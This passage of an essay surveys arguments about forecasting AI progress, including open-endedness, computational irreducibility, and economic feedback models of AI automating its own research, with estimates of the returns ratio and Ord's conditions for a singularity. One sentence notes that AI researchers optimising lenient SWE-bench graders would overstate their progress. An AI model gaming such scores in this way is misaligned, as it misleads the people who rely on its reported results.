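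Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them.

Open-endedness can also have limits. AdA, an AI agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, could practise on 25 billion task variants. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, kept finding strategies that could defeat even people who had studied its earlier ones, but it could never discover anything outside Go. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues judged that large general-purpose models were not yet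 open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents, with models that have a lasting memory in between.

If AI research is open-ended in this sense, forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach, but new evidence keeps improving them. That favours frequently revised forecasts over a single fixed date.

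However, a system can satisfy both inequalities without inventing anything. Take the fluctuating quantity x from the previous section, which noise pushes away from equilibrium and a restoring force pulls back. Suppose the observer knows its equation and measures error as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The expected error rises towards σ²/2κ, without reaching it, as the forecast extends further ahead, so a later value is always slightly harder to predict. Each new observation also reduces the error. Both conditions therefore hold, even though x only fluctuates around the same point. Requiring the error to grow without limit would not solve the problem, because the position of a randomly drifting object would still qualify, so prediction error alone can't distinguish invention from drift.

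### Possibilities that nobody can list

According to the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, the difference is whether the possibilities can be listed in advance. A physicist may not know where a drifting particle will end up, but can list all the places it could be before it moves. Physicists call such a set of possible states a phase space, and an equation of motion describes a path through a phase space specified beforehand. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution keeps changing its own phase space, because organisms find new uses for existing parts, and nobody can list all the uses a part might have. They therefore conclude that nobody can write equations of motion for evolution.

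Technology works in a similar way. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and they later turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. Anyone who tried to list every use of graphics chips in the 1990s would probably have left out this one, which is now the most important.

The argument is strong against any equation meant to describe every organism or invention, but weaker against equations for totals. Longo and colleagues themselves describe how the founders of thermodynamics chose pressure, volume and temperature as their variables and ignored the particles in a gas. They argue that biology offers no such lasting choice, because the relevant variables keep changing too.

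Kauffman has nevertheless proposed a theory that counts possibilities without naming them. *Biocosmology* (2022) denies that anyone can write deterministic governing laws for biology, but it estimates how many possibilities there are using the theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things come from combinations of existing ones. Ten objects can form 45 pairs, or 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty can form 190 pairs, or more than a million combinations. *The TAP equation* (2022) describes the resulting formula, which also allows for objects that disappear and for the greater difficulty of combining many objects at once. The count grows very slowly for a long time and then rises sharply. In the continuous versions of the equation, it reaches infinity at a finite time, so its growth is singular in the sense of the first section.

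*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) claims that this pattern roughly fits the growing complexity of tools since early human ancestors. A rough fit is weak evidence for a date, because the nearly flat part of such a curve contains little information about when it will turn upwards.

Other counts of novelties grow more and more slowly. A reader of a long text keeps meeting new words, but less and less often, a pattern known as Heaps' law. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) reproduces it with an urn of coloured balls. Drawing a familiar colour makes that colour more common, and drawing a colour for the first time adds several new colours to the urn. The model predicts how the number of new colours grows without specifying what they are. Heaps' law relates the number of novelties to the number of draws, not to time, so it doesn't contradict Kauffman's equation. But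 it shows that a process can keep opening up new possibilities without an explosion in the number people find.

A total may also grow regularly without showing what produces it. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (Santoro, 2025) examines how novelties cluster in bursts. Some systems behaved like a single random process, while natural language required a mixture of several, and this difference was not visible from Heaps' law alone. A forecaster who has only the total may therefore extrapolate it correctly for years while assuming the wrong mechanism, which matters once conditions change.

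### Systems without a shortcut

Some systems are hard to predict even when their rules are simple and completely known. An astronomer can find out where the Earth will be in a million years by putting a number into a formula, without following a million orbits. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who gives this example in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2003), argues that many systems allow no such shortcut. He reasons that predicting a system faster than it runs requires a more efficient computation than the system's own. But he proposes that, above a fairly low level of complexity, nearly all systems perform computations of equivalent sophistication, including any computer or brain that tries to predict them. If so, the only general way to learn what such a system will do is to go through roughly as many steps as it does. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

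Computational irreducibility is a different obstacle to prediction from chaos. AI Impacts, a research group, has calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball is hitting. Better information about the starting position would help a little. Wolfram explains in *A New Kind of Science* that predicting an irreducible system requires working through its steps even with complete information.

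In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that scientists rarely want every detail. They studied Wolfram's examples, 256 simple programs known as elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a rule that updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 146, the cells form a complicated, apparently random pattern. They grouped these cells in threes and counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups then followed a much simpler rule: a group remains 1 only if it and both of its neighbours are 1. The simpler rule predicts exactly how large solid patches shrink, but ignores everything smaller.

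They found some simplification of this kind, called coarse-graining, for 240 of the 256 rules. But for rule 110, the only one known for certain to be irreducible, the predictable description they found was trivial, with everything becoming 0 after one step. For the other 16 rules they found no coarse-graining, and could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper.

Wolfram accepts part of the reply. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he writes that an irreducible system always contains infinitely many "pockets" in which prediction takes little effort, and that science works in those pockets. Nobody has shown that AI research is irreducible. Even if it is, one of those pockets might include whether progress will accelerate. The only way to find out is to test whether a simple description predicts anything.

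### Chance in outputs, training and discovery

The unpredictability discussed so far could exist without any randomness. AI development also involves chance, and how much this matters to a forecaster depends on where chance enters.

Language models give different answers to the same question mainly because they choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of probabilities. Users can often make the model always choose the most probable token, but the answers may still differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced most of the remaining variation to the number of requests a server handles together, which changes the order in which chips add rounded numbers and so slightly changes the sums. Suiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, reports that when the company sent 1,000 identical requests, it got 80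 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Thinking Machines treats this variation as an engineering problem and shows how to remove it.

This kind of randomness averages out easily. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 1,000 independent tasks, its overall score will typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points from one attempt to the next. Researchers often keep the best result instead of the average, but even then, success becomes nearly certain with enough independent attempts. An AI system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain proof has a 63% chance of finding it in 1,000 independent attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000.

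Chance also affects training, because developers set a neural network's numbers to random values before training begins, and these can determine what it learns. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks on the same addition problems, changing only the random starting values. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had practised on and one that mostly could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump in ability, even though the probability of success had changed smoothly.

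Something similar happened with a small language model after part of it was reset at random 80 times and each copy was retrained. When 10% of the new training material came from a multiple-choice exam, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at or above the level of guessing. With more than 20%, all the copies reached roughly the level of guessing. A model three times larger reliably reached that level with 10%.

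Variation between training runs averages out over many models, but companies train very few models at the largest scale, and the average may not describe any of them. If 30% of runs learn a skill and the rest do not, the average model has 30% of the skill, but every real model has nearly all of it or nearly none. The variation also shrinks when a forecaster considers hundreds of skills together, provided that chance differences in one skill are uncorrelated with those in the others.

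The timing of discoveries is the most difficult case. If discoveries arrive independently at a steady average rate, a year with 100 expected discoveries will typically bring between 90 and 110, and a year with four expected will typically bring between two and six. For a single discovery, the uncertainty is as large as the expected wait. If it takes ten years on average, there is about a 10% chance that it will arrive in the first year and a 14% chance that it will take more than twenty. The pace of progress is therefore much more predictable when it consists of many small improvements than when it depends on one essential idea. Feedback can also magnify early luck, which widens the range of possible dates.

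### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI companies and governments read forecasts about AI and can change what they do in response, so a published forecast can alter the outcome it describes. Social scientists call this reflexivity. A physical system such as the Atlantic circulation does not respond to forecasts of its collapse. McDonough gives the example of Marx, who predicted that the internal faults of capitalism would lead to revolution. Capitalists could read his published account of those faults and change their practices to prevent the revolution.

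A forecast that AI growth will soon accelerate could change when that happens. Companies might invest more to avoid falling behind, which could bring the date forward, or governments might adopt proposals to pace development, which could push it back. A warning that leads to effective action will later look like a false alarm, and people who score forecasts only by what happened will mark down the forecaster.

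Reflexivity doesn't always make accurate forecasts impossible. Suppose acceleration would begin at the start of 2030 if nobody expected it before 2040, and governments delay acceleration by six months for every year that a forecast falls short of 2040. A forecast of 2030 would then be wrong because it would cause a delay of five years. A forecast of 2035 would also be wrong, because acceleration would begin in the middle of 2032. But a forecast of the start of May 2033 would come true. To find that date, the forecaster has to know how strongly governments will react, and there is very little past experience to base an estimate on.

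### When totals are regular

The main reply to all these arguments is that a total can be predictable even when its parts are not. According to *Prediction* (2010), the air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure on the walls is still steady. When a total is made up of independent contributions of similar size, its random variation as a share of the total is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. With 10²⁵ contributions, that share is less than one part in a trillion. Fermi's forecast depended on the same effect, because nobody could predict when a given uranium atom would split.

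AI training shows a similar contrast. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to past training runs, and they describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as the model grows. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares five sizes of language model, each trained from ten random starts. The overall error falls smoothly, but particular abilities appear suddenly and at random moments in training. They appear when a model learns certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on to predict the next one.

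This reply answers much of what Popper, Vinge and Kauffman argue, since their arguments are strongest about particular ideas, actions and inventions. It also fits Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, in which the observer chooses which features are worth predicting. A research programme can be open-ended to someone trying to predict its next idea, even if its average error next year is fairly predictable.

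A gas behaves regularly because it combines a vast number of small, largely independent contributions under fixed rules. AI research has far fewer contributors, and they use similar chips and read the same papers, so a chip shortage or a new method affects many of them at once. A discovery can also change how research itself works, so the rules may not stay fixed.

The reply fails when one discovery changes the rules. Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* applies to AI an idea from Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes. Sornette argues that the largest events in many systems, which he calls "dragon-kings", come from a mechanism of their own, such as a feedback loop that operates only under certain conditions. Data from ordinary conditions then contain no trace of the mechanism, so fitting a better curve to them can't reveal it. Runchey suggests watching whether the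 conditions for such a change are developing, much as someone might measure the slope of a sand pile without predicting which grain will start the avalanche.

Past discoveries in AI are mixed evidence on how often the rules change. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* describes modern chatbots as the product of a new design, the transformer, which was invented in 2017 and matured in 2022, but notes that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was only a modest improvement over its competitors. Measured progress stayed fairly smooth while the practical usefulness of AI changed a great deal, so a forecaster could have predicted the graph correctly and still missed the more important change in usefulness.

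AI that does its own research would also change the rules. Nearly all the data behind existing trends come from a time when the supply of researchers did not depend on how good the models were. Once it does, we can be much less sure that a trend will continue because it has been smooth so far. But forecasters can describe this change before it happens and write it into an equation, which they can't do for an unknown discovery.

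## The feedback equation and its threshold

Most forecasters who model AI-driven research borrow an equation from economics. In it, research effort produces better technology, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Once AI does the research, better technology also supplies more research effort. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on a single ratio, and published estimates of that ratio fall on both sides of the threshold between the two.

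### From human researchers to AI researchers

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it, counted in researchers. The usual equation adapts a model of technological growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β).

The left-hand side is how much the software improves per unit of time. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes improvement about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ/A^β. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, software that has become twice as good grows at half its earlier percentage rate.

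A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because the population has too. To hold the growth rate constant, E^λ has to rise in proportion to A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E. The quantity r = λ/β is called the returns ratio.

Now suppose AI takes the researchers' place on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computation that a task needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to software quality, E = kA, and the equation becomes

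dA/dt = (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

The percentage growth rate is now cA^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ > β, which is equivalent to r > 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. This condition on r is the doubling test from the first section.

In this literature, r can mean either the ratio λ/β or, as Ord uses it, the whole exponent 1 + ε, where ε = λ − β is the growth exponent. Both pass 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they differ unless β = 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

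The step from E to kA is easy to defend if software improves only by becoming cheaper to run, but harder if new systems are more able rather than more numerous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, keeps the same equation for the second case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gains in ability, and acknowledges that this assumption is questionable. Ord says the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion, which he says nobody has yet properly modelled. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that produced larger gains.

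### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. Ord's exponent is also 1.39 here, only because β is close to 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

Because the doublings shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Adding up the time for every small step from the starting value A₀ to infinity gives

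T = ∫ dA/(cA^(1+ε)) = 1/(εg),

where g = cA₀^ε is the growth rate at the start. A quantity that doubles every 4.5 months at a steady rate grows by ln 2/4.5 = 0.154 a month. With that starting rate, T = 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate.

| Months since AI took over the research | Software quality (start = 1) | Doubling time at that moment |
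|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.9 months |
| 12 | 26 | 1.3 months |
| 15 | 377 | 14 days |
| 16 | 4,100 | 5 days |
| 16.6 | 3.5 million | 9 hours |

In this version, the first doubling takes 3.9 months because growth speeds up along the way. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, growth becomes infinite after 19.0 months instead. Chan and colleagues also get about 17 months, but that is the time until progress is ten times as fast as at the start. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

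The example starts on the day AI takes over all the research, which has not happened, and leaves out any jump in research effort on that day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system needs about half a million tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands frontier companies now employ, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

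Chan and colleagues conclude from the example that progress could accelerate about tenfold if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. They do not predict infinite progress. Li and colleagues, who calculated the date when progress would become infinite, likewise use the figures only as an illustration. Software can't improve forever on fixed chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available, and hardware speed is limited. In the bottom row of the table, software doubles every nine hours, but training a frontier model can now take three months or more. Economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

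Whether there is a date to forecast depends on the form of the equation. Ord considers dA/dt = A log A, in which the percentage growth rate is log A. This rate rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, but it rises too slowly for A to reach infinity in finite time. Modellers usually set dA/dt to a power of A instead, because this form is convenient and covers many kinds of growth. With a power law, however, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, so choosing one rules out cases like Ord's.

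### Estimating the returns ratio

If software quality and research effort both grew at steady rates over some period, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Data for either is hard to find. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose November 2025 article for Epoch AI supplied the values in the worked example, measured research effort by counting the different people who had published papers in a field. They measured software quality by how much less compute it took to train a model to a given standard.

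*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, collects several published estimates of r and adds one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how fast software doubled in different fields with the growth of research inputs, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) studied computer vision, in which programs learn to recognise images, and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs.

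| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Various | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

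Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, so under their model each has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Chan and colleagues cite both ranges and a third from the same work, which runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but their history is short, and spending on chips grew enormously during it.

Most of the six estimates have central values above 1, which is some evidence that the threshold is within reach. The evidence is weaker than that count implies, because two of the estimates cover the same field and each estimate is a ratio of two rough measures.

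The value λ = 1.40 is a reason to doubt the data. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One possible explanation is that the researchers had more and more chips to work with, and that the estimate attributes to researchers some progress that came from the chips. The value of λ affects the predicted date even if r is right. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 lowers ε to 0.28 and delays the singularity in the worked example from 16.7 months to about 23 months. The date is far more sensitive near the threshold. With β at 1.01, an r of 1.05 puts the singularity almost eleven years away.

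Chan and colleagues suggest that estimates of r may be too high because compute has been growing. Some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains when trained with a lot of compute but fairly small ones otherwise. If the number of chips stopped growing, fewer such improvements would be available.

How much this matters depends on which measure of software progress is right. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at frontier companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and pools four estimates of efficiency to get growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r of 1.07. One of the four estimates comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. Of the 6,930-fold gain they accounted for between 2012 and 2023,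 a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain is about 9% a year, and that figure alone would put r at about 0.1. The 4.5-month doubling time in the worked example would put r at about 2.1.

Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates count only improvements to the first and largest stage of training, leaving out improvements to later training and to the tools that companies build around a model. An abler researcher may also achieve more than any number of mediocre ones, so gains in ability may add more to effort than the equation assumes. Counting authors can cause errors in either direction, because a narrow definition of a field leaves out people whose work helped and a broad one includes people whose work didn't.

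### When AI can do only part of the research

The equation above assumes that AI does every task. Tadepalli's model from the first section leaves some tasks to people. It separates "capability", the share of tasks that AI can do, from "efficiency", the amount of research AI does per unit of compute. The supply of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In this model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

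Efficiency alone is not enough because the tasks depend on each other. Faster coding is of limited use if a person still has to choose the experiments. The model represents this dependence with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits how much the others can add. If people must do a share s of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most s^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce alone. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, that limit is about 6 times when people do half the tasks and about 370 times when they do a tenth. For growth to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking fast enough to raise this limit.

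Capability alone fails for a different reason. When AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, so it has no more AI researchers than before. A fixed number of researchers finds ideas more and more slowly.

The exact conditions resemble r > 1. Suppose a 1% improvement in the technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. Acceleration then requires both

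λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

The lower of the two ratios determines how growth behaves in the long run. Neither condition requires AI to do all the research, and some human tasks always remain in the model.

The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. METR's measurements imply that this horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli fits a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks and infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend that came from more chips and gets a capability ratio of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

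Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of the draws. None of the draws with efficiency progress in its slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in its fastest fifth. Forecasters could therefore learn more from a good measurement of how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run than from better data on all the other inputs combined.

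The capability figure relies on the extra assumption that AI research tasks are distributed in length like METR's test tasks. The figure would not hold if a long task, such as judging which research direction matters, resisted automation for some reason other than its length. The model also treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker at that task, so it leaves out intelligence explosions driven by superhuman research judgement.

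### Feedback through chips and the economy

AI could strengthen other feedback loops besides software research. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors, such as software and chip design, in which progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that investment can add machines in today's economy, but in an economy with AI workers it can add labour as well.

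Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth may be strong enough together. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces only 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. Software alone would fall short of the threshold. If the same doubling also produced 0.3 doublings of chips, through better designs and reinvested income, the supply of AI labour would double 1.1 times and growth would accelerate. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the technological and economic loops exceeds the drag from diminishing returns.

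The simulation reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated. This result depends on feedback through chips and factories as well as software, so an estimate of r slightly below 1 for software would not rule it out. But chips and factories take years to build, so these added feedback loops work more slowly than software improvements, which a company can use almost immediately. The six-year figure also assumes the chosen levels of automation, and the simulation does not forecast when companies will reach them.

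### Compute for experiments

Both the basic equation and Tadepalli's model leave out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. If a company gains a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of them may spend their time waiting for compute to run experiments.

How serious this is depends on how well labour can replace compute. Suppose the two start equally important, labour increases a hundredfold and compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If it is 1, output rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, output less than doubles, however much more labour the company adds.

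Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of their model and got divergent results. According to Chan and colleagues, if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training by the same factor.

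Experiments may not have to grow that much, though. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a larger workforce could look for better ways to do so. It could also favour ideas that take little compute to test, or improvements that need no experiment at all. But a small-scale result may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier, which is the same problem that scale-dependent improvements cause for estimates of r. The historical data can't resolve this question because they cover only four companies and one decade, during which labour and compute grew together. An experiment that gave similar research teams very different amounts of compute would be more informative.

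Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding compute and agents to a problem also adds loss and repetition, so models can become central to AI development without setting off a runaway loop. The equation allows for duplication only at a constant rate, whereas on this argument λ would fall as effort grows. An estimate based on thousands of human researchers would then be too optimistic for millions of AI ones.

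### Problems that only the world can supply

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the practice material for most things. The internet contains a vast amount of working code, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice instead of a record of the work. A model trained on writing about a board game may give convincing strategic advice and still play badly.

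Reed considers three ways round this. Systems that learn more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples. Simulations would have to include the preferences of customers, voters or opponents, which nobody knows until those people act. A system that learns on the job might avoid both problems, but its designers would need a wide range of real tasks to tell whether it learns well. Reed therefore expects progress outside coding to depend on slow and expensive use of AI in the real world.

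AI research is an exception to much of this argument. A system can change some training code, run it and see within hours whether the result improved. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's comparison with mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem this year. Patel expects AI research to follow, because there too a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. The two views are compatible, because A in the equation could grow explosively while the ability to run a company or negotiate a treaty improved much more slowly.

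Reed's objection does apply to the feedback loop itself if the checks are poor. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench repairs that automatic graders accept. AI researchers that optimised such a score would overstate their progress, and their successors would be worse at research than the score implied.

### Is the present loop too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress. As Smith summarises the case, AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, further acceleration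 would take exponentially more money and compute, and the pace of progress showed no sign of increasing.

The equation already includes diminishing returns, so they do not rule out an explosion by themselves. In the worked example, β is 1.01, so ideas get harder to find about as fast as the software improves, but growth still accelerates because λ is larger than β. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more spending than the last. This makes an explosion less likely than if the cost of progress were constant. To rule one out, they would have to show that this cost rises faster than AI can add to research effort.

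Naam's point about the pace of progress has held up less well. Six weeks later, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. This does not show that the loop sustains itself, because the speed-up could still fade.

The estimate of 5 to 10 uses the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper for their view that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), call its numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much an improvement in AI ability speeds up the search for better algorithms. They discuss several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they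 can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam's figure also describes the loop as it is now, whereas r describes what would happen after full automation. A loop that is several times too weak while people do most of the work can still pass the threshold as AI takes over more of it. Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human oversight in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he agrees with the sceptics that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

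The companies hold much of the evidence that could narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments, and chips for running AI systems that do research. Economists could use those figures to begin separating the contribution of research effort from that of compute, which are mixed together in public data.

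## Why the length of the feedback loop matters

In the previous section's equation, growth reaches infinity partly because every improvement in AI software speeds up research at once. In practice, developers have to build, train and deploy an improved system before it can do research. In August 2026, Ord showed that growth can approach a singularity only if this waiting time shrinks towards zero. He also showed that, even with no waiting, growth can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity.

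### Acceleration without a singularity

Suppose the growth of software quality A depends only on its current level, so that dA/dt = f(A). Adding up the time dA/f(A) that each small gain takes, as in the worked example, gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (The function f must also stay above zero, or growth would stop partway.) The power law A^(1+ε) meets the condition for every positive ε.

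Under Ord's equation from the previous section, dA/dt = A log A, A does not reach infinity in finite time. The time needed to grow from A₀ to A is log log A − log log A₀, which rises without limit as A increases. If L = log A, then dL/dt = L, so L grows exponentially and A is the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, A reaches 100 after 0.69 units of time, 10,000 after another 0.69 and 100 million after another 0.69.

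This equation shows why measurements over a limited range can't determine whether growth is singular. A log A gives faster growth than A^1.1 at every level from 10 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but only A^1.1 leads to a singularity, because whether the integral converges depends only on growth at still higher levels.

A small change to a growth equation can determine whether it has a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has no singularity, but that squaring the bracket produces one at t = 1. Ord thinks A log A growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. He concedes that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow range, and that the range would matter little if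 feedback were continuous.

### Growth in rounds

Feedback usually comes in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to work well, but in AI development one step can take months.

Let Aₙ be the level of AI after n rounds of improvement. Each round adds an amount that depends on the current level:

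Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time, but the sequence only reaches 2 after one round. The sequence grows super-exponentially, but every term is finite because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The generation time Tₙ is how long round n takes. Epidemiologists and nuclear physicists use the same term for the average time from one infection or fission to those it causes. Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

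- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays bounded. But if the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and A passes every finite level by then.

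Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If round n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows far faster than exponentially from one round to the next, but there is no singularity because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A, the rounds take about 101 months in total and the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity after roughly eight years. Steepness is rise divided by run, and in this model a curve can become infinitely steep in a finite time only if the run shrinks to zero.

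### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind four decades ago. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers work on making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

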